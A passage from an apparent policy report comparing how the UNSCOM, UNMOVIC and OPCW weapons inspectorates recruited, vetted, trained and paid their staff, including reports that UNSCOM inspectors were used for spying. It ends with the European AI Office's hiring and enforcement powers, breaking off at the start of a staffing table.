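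The Council had decided that Iraq should pay for the inspections, but for years Iraq refused to sell oil on the UN's terms, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. *Letter dated 4 December 1991 from the Executive Chairman* (Ekéus, 1991) thanks Kuwait and Saudi Arabia for gifts that had kept UNSCOM running and warns that it would be critically short of funds early the next year. In October 1996 UNSCOM was still warning that it might have to start closing down its work in Iraq in January. Oil sales made its finances more secure at the end of that year.

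Even then, UNSCOM still relied on borrowed staff. In 1998 its headquarters had over 60 people, more than 40 of them lent by governments. Lack of money explains why UNSCOM began by borrowing staff, but not fully why it was still doing so seven years later.

### Who vetted the inspectors

The lending governments did most of the vetting. They picked the candidates and, in the Air Force's case, arranged the medical checks. Ekéus could vouch for his core staff because he had worked with many of them, but he could not have known every photographer and technician. Britain refused to name its inspectors even to Parliament, citing their personal security. A minister said only that they had the skills UNSCOM had asked for (Hansard, 1991).

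In the second half of 1991, UNSCOM set up a unit for information from governments and staffed it with people trained to handle sensitive material. Only certain senior staff could discuss such information with national authorities. These measures helped keep inspection plans from Iraq and reassure the governments that supplied intelligence, but they could do little about a technician secretly working for his own government.

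UNSCOM also could not keep its distance from intelligence services, because it needed their help to find hidden weapons. When Ekéus first asked many governments what they knew about Iraq's programmes, only the United States replied. Other governments shared more later, as UNSCOM showed that it could keep a secret.

### The spying reports of 1998 and 1999

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of working for American intelligence, and in November 1997 it ordered American inspectors out of the country. By the summer of 1998, accusations of American interference were also appearing in the Western press, but the most damaging reports came after the inspections had ended.

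Gellman (1999) reported in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Washington Post, 6 January) that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had evidence against UNSCOM that he considered convincing. His confidants said inspectors had helped the United States collect intercepted communications, which it then used to try to undermine the Iraqi regime. They acknowledged that the eavesdropping was partly meant to help find weapons.

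On 2 March, a second report, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), said that American intelligence services had placed agents and spying equipment in inspection teams for three years. It was worse for the United States than the first report but better for UNSCOM in one respect, because it said UNSCOM had not known. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this spying from the eavesdropping that the Clinton administration had already confirmed, which intercepted the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. In the secret operation, American technicians hid antennas in equipment they had installed and were operating, and picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. That information had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task.

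Other accounts differed on who was involved. IPS's *No Signs of Thaw on Iraq* (1999) reports former inspector Scott Ritter's claim that as many as nine CIA officials had worked with UNSCOM while the agency was involved in a plot against Saddam Hussein. Vest and Madsen (1999) point out that the New York Times described a single CIA spy, while Time magazine described several agents from the Defense Intelligence Agency. They add that France and Russia had also used inspectors as spies. The Independent's *Another kind of inspector called* summarizes a BBC programme that alleged Britain and the United States had used information from UNSCOM to choose bombing targets.

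Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus in 1997, denied that UNSCOM was involved in spying. "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not," he told the Boston Globe, in a remark reprinted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. After the March report, a White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said that all of it was to help UNSCOM find concealed weapons. He would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. The best argument in UNSCOM's defence, from a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, is that inspectors had to penetrate Iraq's security units because those units were hiding the weapons.

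That is a good defence of the operation UNSCOM knew about, at least as long as the intercepts were used to find weapons, but it does not excuse the hidden antennas. Butler may have been sincere about his own organization but wrong about some of the people working in it.

The Compendium does not settle which reports were true. But UNMOVIC concedes that it was "sometimes difficult to demonstrate objectively" that lent personnel answered only to the Commission. It also acknowledges a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American and, perhaps to a lesser degree, British influence.

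### Did the loans bring UNSCOM down?

Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM on 31 October 1998, and UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors on 16 December, shortly before American and British air strikes. The main newspaper reports of the spying came out in January and March 1999, after inspections had ended. This order of events makes it hard to accept Vest and Madsen's argument that the spying revelations ended UNSCOM.

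Iraq had also been obstructing inspectors since the summer of 1991, when its soldiers fired warning shots at a nuclear team, and it admitted in 1995 that it had hidden weapons and documents. It seems to have concluded that sanctions would stay in place however much it cooperated. Meanwhile, the Security Council was increasingly divided. A Washington Institute report on a policy forum blames UNSCOM's "shaky political support" and notes that some permanent members disliked its tough approach. An inspectorate staffed entirely by UN employees would have faced the same problems.

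Still, the loans did harm. If the March report is right, Iraq's suspicions were partly justified while inspections were under way, and UNMOVIC says such suspicions contributed to the breakdown in late 1998. The reports then made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Arms Control Today judged that they might have "fatally undermined" its credibility, and the Council replaced it in December 1999.

If UNSCOM had employed its staff directly, it would have chosen its own technicians, who would have depended on the UN for their salaries and next posts. Instead, the United States could supply both the equipment and the people who ran it, and UNSCOM had no good way to check what else those people were doing. Direct employment would not have ruled out spying, since an intelligence service can recruit a UN employee too. UNSCOM would still have needed intelligence from governments, and probably some of their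 equipment.

Secondment was the main reason the inspections began so quickly. On this evidence, it also gave Iraq a grievance and the United States an opportunity, but it was not the main reason the inspections ended. UNMOVIC gave up some speed by hiring most of its staff as UN employees.

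## UNMOVIC, 2000 to 2003: UN employees and a trained roster

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. Its resolution made the new commission's staff international civil servants, bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter to answer only to the organization. Article 101, which also applied, requires the UN to hire for efficiency, competence and integrity, and to recruit from as wide a range of countries as possible. Earlier that year a panel reviewing the Iraq inspections had called for a body with "a clear United Nations identity". After the accusations against UNSCOM's borrowed staff, that meant putting the inspectors on the UN payroll. UNMOVIC could afford this because it inherited UNSCOM's income, 0.8 per cent of the proceeds from Iraq's UN-controlled oil sales.

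UNMOVIC first needed a chairman to do the hiring. The Secretary-General nominated Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, but Russia rejected him, and France and China asked for more consultations. The Council then agreed on Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA during the 1991 inspections. He started work on 1 March 2000, according to UNMOVIC's chronology. Filling the post had taken 75 days from UNMOVIC's creation, eight days longer than UNSCOM had needed to begin its first inspection.

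### Who stayed from UNSCOM

By the time Blix submitted his organizational plan in April 2000, about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. The rest could apply for the new UN posts, but those on government contracts had to compete with outside candidates. The UNMOVIC Compendium estimates that the new commission kept "perhaps around one third" of the experienced staff. Roughly the same share was still there in April, so most of the losses were probably due to the sixteen months without inspections, not the new employment rules.

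The new staff took over an archive of more than a million documents and were still becoming familiar with it a year after the resolution.

### Finding candidates

Blix began with the core posts in New York, as his plan had proposed, and built up the roster while he waited for Iraq to let inspectors in.

On 13 March 2000 Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's executive chairman, wrote to every UN member state, and to Switzerland, which had not yet joined, asking for help in finding specialists. Many people also applied on their own, according to UNMOVIC's *First quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000). Governments could still suggest names, as they had for UNSCOM, but UNMOVIC now interviewed the candidates itself and chose some for headquarters and others for the roster.

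It is hard to tell how many good candidates there were. In November 2000 UNMOVIC wrote to governments again to make sure it would have enough people for its third course, but three months later its *Fourth quarterly report* (2001) called the number of qualified people who wanted to serve "gratifying". The report also noted that governments had previously done most of the recruiting and training, which was now the commission's job. UNMOVIC's New York offices were so overcrowded that it had to find more rooms before it could fill some of its vacancies.

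### What the course taught

Everyone chosen for headquarters or the roster had to take UNMOVIC's general training course, which normally lasted about a month. The *Second quarterly report* (2000) describes the first course, held in the United States that summer. Trainees learned about UNSCOM's work, the Council's resolutions and what inspectors could demand of Iraq. They also studied Iraq's weapons programmes and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. For example, Iraq had made biological agents at a plant built to produce foot-and-mouth vaccine.

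Trainees also received separate instruction in their own fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, missiles, or the monitoring of exports and imports. They learned inspection techniques and safety procedures, and the wider programme covered how to take and analyse samples. Academics from Columbia University lectured on Iraq's history, politics, economy, society and religion.

The course was meant to give people from very different backgrounds a common level of knowledge. It also let them work together before they went to Iraq, whereas UNSCOM's teams had often met only days before an inspection. Because UNMOVIC bought most of its own equipment, it could train people on the instruments they would use.

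The month-long general course included visits to relevant sites but left little time for practice. From April 2001 UNMOVIC added advanced courses, many of them on practical inspection skills. For one of these, 15 chemical experts spent two weeks in Beijing. By May 2002 more than 80 people from the roster had attended an advanced course, and UNMOVIC was separately training headquarters staff to lead inspections.

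UNMOVIC still relied on governments for much of its training. Host countries provided training facilities, safety instructors and site visits, and the lecturers on the early courses charged no fee. The United States, whose influence over UNSCOM had caused much trouble, was the first host.

The table shows the seven general courses. The roster figures are from after each course. The headquarters figures are the nearest available and count only professional staff.

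| Course | Host country | Dates | Trainees | Roster | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 11 July – 10 August 2000 | 44 | 23 | 42 |
| 2 | France | 7 November – 8 December 2000 | 58 | about 72 (expected) | 43 |
| 3 | Austria | 19 February – 23 March 2001 | 52 | over 120 (expected) | 44 |
| 4 | Canada | 28 May – 28 June 2001 | 59 | 178 | 46 |
| 5 | Switzerland | 18 February – 22 March 2002 | 54 | 230 | 58 |
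| 6 | Austria | 7 October – 8 November 2002 | 54 | 267 | 73 |
| 7 | Austria | 20 January – 7 February 2003 | 59 | – | 75 |

The courses trained 380 people of 55 nationalities, and very few seem to have failed or dropped out. After the sixth course, UNMOVIC had trained 321 people and had 267 on its roster. Most of the other 54 were probably working at headquarters, where 49 staff had taken the course by February 2003. If a place on the roster counts as an appointment, nearly everyone trained was appointed. UNMOVIC had interviewed people before training them, and they could join the roster without giving up their jobs.

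### Keeping the roster and calling people up

People on a roster may lose interest while they wait. UNMOVIC sent its trainees a newsletter and invited some back for advanced courses. The roster still shrank from 230 to 220 in the summer of 2002, when there was no general course, although some of those who left may have moved to headquarters, which was hiring.

When UNMOVIC needed people from the roster, it hired them as UN staff on short-term contracts. Articles 100 and 101 then applied to them as they did to headquarters staff. Afterwards they returned to their previous positions, as Blix explained in a March 2003 statement published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

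The inspectors were less independent than the legal rules suggest. UNMOVIC paid them during a mission, but those who normally worked in government laboratories would soon return to the same managers, who decided on their promotions. Still, they were more independent than UNSCOM's inspectors, whose governments paid them throughout.

UNMOVIC allowed a few exceptions. New Zealand lent medical and communications staff, Switzerland supplied workers to refurbish the Baghdad offices, and private companies provided the aircrews.

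### Waiting for Iraq

The first inspection took place on 27 November 2002, nearly three years after the resolution. Iraq caused the delay by refusing to admit inspectors, arguing that it had already met its obligations and that there was nothing left to inspect. UNMOVIC spent much of that time training.

After its first training course ended in August 2000, UNMOVIC reported that it had enough trained people to begin preparatory activities in Iraq. This was five months after Blix wrote to governments for candidates. But his spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, told AFP (2000) that a dozen people in Iraq would not be enough for full operations. UNMOVIC considered itself ready for its full tasks by the end of May 2001, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2001), but waited another eighteen months to begin them.

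UNMOVIC needed about five months to recruit and train a small group, and fifteen months from Blix's arrival to reach what it regarded as full readiness. These figures may overstate how long the work has to take, since UNMOVIC had little reason to hurry. It left months between courses, and it put off hiring field staff and helicopters because they would have been expensive and idle. The *Seventh quarterly report* (2001) gives the same reason for keeping headquarters small. UNMOVIC began filling the empty posts only in the spring of 2002, when talks with Iraq made inspections look more likely. Some of the new staff that year were analysts hired to check Iraq's import contracts, so not all of the growth at headquarters added to the inspection force.

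### Nineteen days

On 16 September 2002 Iraq announced that inspectors could return. The two sides discussed practical arrangements, and on 8 November the Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which strengthened the inspectors' powers and gave them 45 days to resume work. Iraq confirmed on 13 November that it would comply.

An advance party of about 30 people from UNMOVIC and the IAEA landed in Baghdad on 18 November, and technicians began restoring UNSCOM's old offices at the Canal Hotel. The first 11 UNMOVIC inspectors arrived a week later. They all came from headquarters and covered all three of the commission's fields, according to the *Eleventh quarterly report* (2002). They began inspecting on 27 November, 19 days after the resolution and 26 days before the deadline. UNMOVIC had inherited UNSCOM's right to bring inspectors into Iraq without waiting for Iraq to approve each one.

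Inspectors from the roster followed. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reports that UNMOVIC had more than 100 inspectors and 58 support staff in Iraq on 23 January 2003, eight weeks after the first inspection. At the end of February, while one group was replacing another, UNMOVIC had 202 staff there from 60 countries, including 84 inspectors. It had also just trained another 59 people in Vienna, in a course shortened to three weeks.

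By the time UNMOVIC withdrew on 18 March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion, it had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, more than six a day. Blix did not think he was short of inspectors. In a statement to the Security Council that month, reproduced by the website Al-Bab, he said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many experts.

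In March 2006, three years after the last inspection, more than 300 members of the roster confirmed that they were still available.

### The people UNMOVIC could not find

UNMOVIC had enough inspectors overall but lacked some skills. The Compendium lists chemical process engineers as hard to recruit, along with the munitions, missile and fermenter experts who had been scarce in UNSCOM's time. The roster helped because UNMOVIC could look for a specific kind of expert without offering a permanent job. But no recruitment method could fix the shortage of people who had mass-produced chemical or biological weapons, because only a handful existed.

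UNMOVIC also wanted more knowledge of weapons themselves among its staff and in its training, because Iraq was full of ordinary munitions and inspectors had to be able to pick out the remains of a banned weapon among them.

Interpreters were another continuing problem. They had to understand both the technical subject and the jargon Iraqis used for it. UNMOVIC also needed women to inspect private homes and the parts of facilities set aside for women, but in February 2003 only 13 of the 75 professionals at headquarters were women.

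UNSCOM's small staff had both run inspections and analysed the results, which left them too little time for analysis. UNMOVIC therefore created separate divisions for the two jobs and planned to rotate people between them. But it chose its chief inspectors only from headquarters staff, so its most experienced people were needed both to lead inspections and to write reports in New York for the Security Council.

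On 7 December 2002, ten days after inspections began, Iraq submitted a declaration of more than 12,000 pages. Blix had to brief the Council on it before Christmas and again in early January, while UNMOVIC was building up its force in Iraq. The two divisions ended up in what the Compendium calls a "tug of war" over experienced staff. The Compendium suggests that rotation might have worked once the roster inspectors had gained more experience, but the mission ended after less than four months.

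### Nationality and expertise

UNMOVIC put more weight on geographical distribution than UNSCOM had. This could have made its inspectors less expert, because only a few countries had people who had worked on chemical or biological weapons, and recruiting from other countries might have left fewer places for them. UNMOVIC wanted more weapons knowledge, which lends this criticism some support.

But UNSCOM had struggled to find many of the same specialists even though it drew heavily on the countries most likely to have them, so UNMOVIC's wider recruitment cannot have been the main cause of the shortage. An inspection team also needs people who understand ordinary factories, computers and purchasing records, and many countries can supply them.

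The Compendium argues that the mix of nationalities was a strength. Inspectors from countries without weapons programmes brought other skills and sometimes tempered their colleagues' judgments. With so many countries represented, Iraq could not plausibly accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. UNMOVIC staff wrote this assessment, so they were judging their own recruitment. It is also hard to measure how much the mix helped. Iraq nearly always gave UNMOVIC prompt access, but American forces were gathering in the region at the time, and this probably mattered more than the inspectors' nationalities.

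UNMOVIC has the stronger argument on credibility. Suspicion of the inspectors' loyalties had damaged UNSCOM, and UNMOVIC could obtain rare expertise without filling its teams with people from a few powerful countries. In February 2003, for example, it had to decide whether Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. The *Twelfth quarterly report* (2003) describes how UNMOVIC invited missile experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States to New York for two days to review the evidence. The commission then concluded that the missile broke the limit and ordered Iraq to start destroying it by 1 March.

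## The OPCW, 1993 to 2004: training inspectors before the treaty took effect

Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but parliaments were so slow to ratify it that it took effect only on 29 April 1997. The OPCW's planners needed to have inspectors trained by then. A few years later, UNMOVIC similarly trained its inspectors while it waited for Iraq to let them in.

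### A date nobody could predict

The convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, but no earlier than January 1995. At first the planners aimed for January 1995. In December 1993 Ian Kenyon, the head of the Preparatory Commission's secretariat, assumed that the first course for inspectors would begin in mid-August 1994, according to the OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission*.

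By that August, only 14 states had ratified. The count reached 18 in December 1994 and 45 a year later. On 2 August 1996, when 60 states had ratified, Kenyon wrote to member states about the start of training. He changed the proposed date on 3 September and again on 16 September, the day Cameroon became the 64th state to ratify. No other state ratified until Hungary did on 31 October, which fixed the treaty's starting date (OPCW Preparatory Commission, *Report of the Commission*, December 1996).

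The planners did not know how much there would be to inspect, either. The United States and Russia had declared that they possessed chemical weapons, but neither had ratified the treaty. Without them, the OPCW would have far fewer weapons to check and need fewer people who understood munitions. In December 1996, a month before training began, several delegations warned that the assumptions behind the OPCW's first budget might prove wrong. The Commission agreed to prepare a draft with several options. The United States ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect, and Russia ratified in November.

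### Money held back until the 65th ratification

The Preparatory Commission divided its work into two phases with separate budgets. The first budget paid for a secretariat of 123 people, who drafted rules and made plans. The second phase was to begin with the 65th ratification and last the 180 days until the treaty took effect. It added 106 posts, and inspector training could not start until this phase, according to the *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997).

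Governments had a good reason to withhold the money. If about 150 people had started training in August 1994, they would have finished around the end of that year and then had nothing to inspect for more than two years. At the salaries the OPCW offered junior inspectors in 1997, employing them would have cost about $8 million a year.

The drawback was that almost everything expensive had to happen in six months. In July 1996 the Commission tried to gain time by inviting states to pay their share of the second budget early, into an account that would stay blocked until the 65th ratification. It also told Kenyon to make arrangements with training centres so that courses could begin promptly afterwards (OPCW Preparatory Commission's July *Report of the Commission* (1996)).

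Even so, many states were slow to pay. The second budget, of 30.4 million Dutch guilders, took effect on 31 October 1996. In mid-April 1997, two weeks before the treaty took effect, 97 states still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders, more than a third of that budget. The secretariat had filled only 175 of its 229 posts.

### What the planners could do without the money

Designing a course costs much less than running one, and several governments had started work early. In 1990, before negotiators had finished the treaty, Switzerland set up a national group on training future inspectors. In April 1993 Finland, France and Bulgaria each submitted papers on training or inspectors' qualifications, and Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint proposal.

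By December 1993 the Commission had adopted a course in three modules. It had also agreed on the contract terms to offer candidates before they started and on how to share the costs with governments that hosted the training. Its experts worked out the detailed content in 1994 and began certifying the courses that governments offered. India ran a six-week pilot of the first module in early 1995, with places for 20 people, at a defence research establishment in Gwalior.

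Getting offers of places to train was harder than getting a syllabus. In 1994 and 1995 the experts repeatedly reported too few offers for the second and third modules. Some governments had offered courses but no discount on meals and accommodation, and the experts asked them to reconsider. In March 1996 the Commission authorized Kenyon to conclude an agreement with each host government (OPCW Preparatory Commission's March *Report of the Commission* (1996)).

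The secretariat was recruiting at the same time. By March 1995 it had screened 1,413 applications and found that 49 per cent did not meet the basic requirements in the vacancy notices. That left about 720 people for roughly 150 places, but the experts still noted shortages of candidates. The delay probably contributed, because someone who applied in 1994 had to wait until 1997 for a course, with no way of knowing when it would start.

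The experts considered shortening the course or excusing trainees from parts they already knew, but decided that everyone should attend all 20 weeks. They wanted trainees from different countries and professions to learn from one another and become a team. A shared course would also let the instructors compare trainees and pick out future team leaders.

### Twenty weeks in fourteen countries

The first course, for what the OPCW called Training Group A, began with 148 trainees on 12 January 1997, 73 days after Hungary's ratification. The course lasted 20 weeks (140 days), so it would have had to begin within 40 days of that ratification to finish before the treaty took effect. The secretariat did not announce the final distribution of trainees until 13 December 1996, after that deadline had passed.

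Group A finished on 31 May 1997, a month after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997). A later account gives 20 May, but that would make the course only 18 weeks long. The overrun did less harm than it might have because designation could take up to two months after the treaty took effect. By 23 May, before the course ended, the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, had chosen whom to appoint.

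The first module lasted seven weeks and gave everyone a common foundation. In the second, trainees split up for specialist courses. Russia's defence ministry, for example, ran two four-week courses on destroying chemical weapons, one in March and one in April. The third module consisted of trial inspections, and Italy, Romania and the Czech Republic were among the hosts. Judging by the dates, the specialist courses lasted about eight weeks and the trial inspections about five.

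Much of the teaching took place in 14 countries: Britain, China, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Romania, Russia, Slovakia and Switzerland. The OPCW explained in *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004) that this was because only a few of the recruits had any experience of chemical weapons or of how states produce them. The secretariat could not teach the subject by itself, so it relied on the few member states that had worked with such weapons and on others with programmes for protecting people against them.

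The secretariat provided much of the equipment. It had bought about 15,000 items by April 1997, and trainees were using three quarters of them. They could therefore practise with the instruments they would take on inspections, as UNMOVIC's trainees did three years later.

At the end of the second module, 32 trainees left the course and went home. They were due to return to The Hague and begin inspection duties in late June in the United States, where plants were already destroying chemical weapons. They apparently missed the trial inspections and so started work with less practice than their colleagues.

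### How many trainees became inspectors

In May 1997 the OPCW counted 146 trainees, two fewer than had started. It could appoint only citizens of states that had joined the treaty, and this rule excluded more people than poor performance did.

| Group A trainees, May 1997 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed as inspectors | 110 | 75% |
| Appointed as inspection assistants | 4 | 3% |
| Still on probation | 7 | 5% |
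| Citizens of states that had not ratified | 25 | 17% |

The yield was 114 appointed out of 146 trained, or 78 per cent. But only 121 of the trainees were eligible, and the OPCW appointed 94 per cent of those. (The 32 people it did not appoint are not the 32 who left early to prepare for work in the United States. The seven on probation, for instance, were still taking the third module.)

Judging from the OPCW's figures alone, the 94 per cent success rate could mean that it had chosen its trainees well, or that it was reluctant to fail anyone when it urgently needed inspectors.

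The OPCW later hired at least 13 of the 25 ineligible trainees, about half a year late. By January 1998 it had hired 122 inspectors and four assistants from Group A (OPCW, 1998), which raised the yield to 86 per cent. They included seven Russians and six Iranians, whose countries had ratified the treaty only in November 1997.

Admitting trainees from states that had not ratified the treaty was risky, but probably right. Only 68 states had ratified when training began, and the United States and Russia were not among them. Restricting the course to citizens of those 68 states would have excluded the two countries with the most experience of chemical weapons. The decision would have looked much worse if either country had stayed out of the treaty.

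The 126 people hired from Group A came from 48 countries. India supplied the most, with 13, while five were American and four British. By January 1998 the OPCW had carried out 134 inspections in 22 countries.

### Group B and the missing munitions specialists

The OPCW expected to need 211 inspectors eventually, so it began recruiting a second group before the first had finished training. It wanted at least 90 more trainees. The table compares that target with the candidates it had in May 1997.

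| Specialism | Trainees wanted | Shortlisted or on reserve list | Due for interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons and munitions | 40 | 9 | 13 |
| Chemical industry | 39 | 48 | 22 |
| Paramedics | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor | 1 | – | – |

The OPCW had only 22 munitions candidates for 40 places, so it would have fallen short even if all of them had passed the interview and accepted. For the chemical industry, it had 70 candidates for 39 places. Some of these candidates had applied the year before, and the secretariat was writing to ask whether they were still interested.

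The job requirements help explain the difference. Industry specialists needed a degree in chemistry or chemical engineering and at least six years of practical experience inside chemical plants, or ten years for the higher grade, P-4. Time spent in sales, business management or government administration did not count. Though these requirements were demanding, many countries had people who could meet them.

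Munitions specialists needed a science or engineering degree, a certificate from a chemical defence school or similar experience, and six years of work with explosives and munitions. They also had to have handled chemical warfare agents. Few people outside a small number of armed forces and defence laboratories could have done that legally. The OPCW was recruiting from much the same pool as UNSCOM, which had also struggled to find munitions specialists, and UNMOVIC, which would struggle later.

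The missing paramedics may have been easier to find, since the OPCW asked for only two years' experience and many armed forces and ambulance services employ paramedics with that much. The OPCW asked governments to circulate its vacancy notices, including one for paramedics, with a closing date of 15 July 1997.

By January 1998 the OPCW had received up to 1,500 applications for Group B and chosen 79 trainees, about 5 per cent of the applicants. It later put the number at 82, which was still fewer than planned. The trainees came from 37 countries, with ten from the United States, the most from any one country. They trained from 12 January to 29 May 1998, partly in nine host countries. The OPCW took about a year to go from vacancy notice to trained inspectors, four months less than the IAEA takes now. It continued to rely on courses run by governments, and in May 1997 its members had adopted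 rules for certifying future ones (OPCW's *Guidelines for the Certification of Training Courses Offered by Member States*, 1997).

### Vetting and conditions

Group B candidates had to be citizens of states that had joined the treaty before training began, a stricter rule than the one for Group A. The stricter rule spared the OPCW the cost of training people it might never be able to hire. Governments had to confirm their candidates' citizenship.

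The OPCW did most of the other checks itself. Candidates had to provide any information relevant to their suitability, or let the secretariat obtain it. Secretariat staff then interviewed shortlisted candidates. At UNSCOM, by contrast, the governments that lent inspectors had done most of the vetting. But the OPCW's vacancy notices contain no requirement for a security clearance, and without its own intelligence service, the OPCW could do little to find out whether a candidate was secretly working for a government.

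Everyone selected had to pass a medical examination. Most trainees also had to qualify to work in full protective clothing around chemical agents. The age limit for specialists was 55, and candidates over 50 took an extra fitness test. Inspectors had to sign a secrecy agreement as a condition of their contracts, because they would see confidential information about weapons and companies' production methods.

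### The pay

During the 20-week course, trainees received 75 per cent of their base salary. For a P-4 trainee without dependants, this was $3,001 a month, plus a daily allowance. Base salary did not include the supplement that the UN system pays for the local cost of living, so the stipend was 57 per cent of what the same person would earn as an inspector. The OPCW also reserved the right not to appoint any of the trainees after the course.

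Applicants therefore had to resign or persuade their employers to hold their jobs open, then spend five months on reduced pay with no guarantee of a post. This probably suited government scientists and military officers better than engineers in private companies, because a government that wanted its nationals in the inspectorate had a reason to grant them leave.

Inspectors were well paid once appointed. A P-4 inspector without dependants earned $63,289 a year after tax, and a P-3 inspector $53,272. Some also received help with rent and their children's education. In the United States, the median pay of chemical engineers in 1998 was about $65,000 before tax, according to official figures, so a P-4 inspector took home more than a typical chemical engineer there. The gap was narrower for engineers with the ten years' experience that a P-4 post required, who would usually have earned more than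 the median. Candidates from poorer countries probably gained much more by joining the OPCW.

The applications also suggest that pay was not the main obstacle. The OPCW offered munitions and industry specialists the same salaries, yet it had almost twice as many industry candidates as places and barely half the munitions candidates it needed. A higher salary might have attracted a few more munitions experts, but it could not have increased the number of people who had six years' experience.

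The job had other drawbacks. Inspectors spent long periods away from The Hague, worked on weekends and holidays, and had fixed-term contracts that could be extended. The Preparatory Commission had worried about keeping good staff since 1993, when it asked Kenyon to look into possible problems with recruiting and retaining professionals.

### Group C: seven weeks in 2004

The OPCW did not train another large group for almost six years. By 2004 it needed about 40 new inspectors, because some had left since 1998 and a new limit on length of service had begun to apply. It planned to train them in two groups, one early in the year and one near the end. The first, Group C, had 20 people from 20 countries.

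Their course lasted seven weeks, about a third as long as those of Groups A and B. The inspectorate had originally planned 10 to 14 weeks, possibly including two to four weeks of practical training in member states. The OPCW explained that discussions of the 2004 budget then made clear there would be no new money for training.

The OPCW saved money by hiring the inspectors in Group C before training them. They received three-year contracts immediately, so the OPCW did not have to pay them a trainee's daily allowance or fly them home and back between the course and the job. Applicants also no longer risked training for months without getting a post. The OPCW took on more risk in return, because anyone who failed the course would already have been its employee, but everyone passed.

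The OPCW's own staff did most of the teaching, in The Hague. Four weeks of general training covered the treaty, the types of inspection, the chemistry of the weapons and the use of equipment. Trainees sat two written examinations, then had five days of field exercises and six days of training in their own specialism. An American official taught a three-day safety course that US law requires for anyone inspecting American destruction plants. The group finished with four days at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, learning to treat casualties and use radios in a contaminated area.

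The course was short, but the staff spent 570 working days developing it, more than 28 for each new inspector, and prepared 175 lectures. About 100 people contributed in addition to their normal duties, and they wrote many of the lectures outside working hours. Each trainee received 5,000 pages of material, about 100 for every day of the course.

Seven weeks could be enough because the new inspectors would continue to learn on the job. The OPCW put them on teams with experienced colleagues and left some subjects for later, including how to investigate an alleged chemical attack. In 1997 it had no experienced inspectors of its own, so Group A had to learn much more before its first inspection. Comparing 20 weeks with seven therefore exaggerates how much more efficient the OPCW had become. The 570 days also exclude the time that senior inspectors later spent helping newcomers.

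### The limit on length of service

In 2003 the OPCW began to apply a limit on how long its staff could serve. The limit is normally seven years, and the OPCW's job advertisements have long described it as a "non-career organisation".

There are good arguments for limiting how long inspectors can serve. Regular departures open posts to people from more countries, which matters when each country wants some of its nationals in a corps of about 200. Newly recruited engineers have also worked in modern plants more recently than someone who left industry ten years earlier. And an organization without permanent staff can change its mix of skills as its work changes. For example, the OPCW would need fewer munitions specialists once states had destroyed their declared weapons.

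The main drawback of the seven-year limit on inspectors' service is the loss of expertise that took years to build. An inspector who has visited many plants knows where records tend to be incomplete and which explanations are plausible, and a seven-week course cannot teach all of that. The limit also makes recruitment a permanent burden. With 211 inspectors, the OPCW would have to replace at least 30 a year, whereas the IAEA hires 15 to 25.

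The OPCW's early hiring made this harder. In 2004 the vast majority of its inspectors still came from Groups A and B. If everyone had served exactly seven years from appointment, nearly the whole corps would have left in 2004 and 2005. The OPCW avoided this by staggering departures, which it called "managed attrition". But most of the inspectors it was relying on to train Group C on the job would soon have to leave under the seven-year limit.

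## The European AI Office: hiring AI experts on civil-service terms

The European AI Office is the nearest thing so far to a multinational inspectorate for frontier AI. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has been hiring AI experts from the EU's 27 member states since 2024. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, against companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It checks companies, whereas the IAEA and the OPCW check states, and it works mainly through documents and remote access to models. But it still needs people who can judge whether a frontier lab's account of its model is true, and it has to hire them on civil-service terms.

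The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can demand technical documentation and evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

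The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A staff shortage evidently did not stop it from using its simplest power within about three weeks of gaining it, but evaluating a model takes scarcer skills than requesting information.

Unlike the OPCW's planners, the office also had the advantage of knowing its starting date. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, which left two years to recruit before enforcement began.

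### From 60 people to 145

Euronews (2024) reported that in May 2024 the Commission announced an office of 140 people, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. The rest came from an existing Commission unit. The later figures in the table come from Voss (2024), *Getting serious about AI rules*; Kroet (2025), *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*; Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*; and Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

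| Date | Staff | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 60 | 140 in all |
| December 2024 | about 85 | – |
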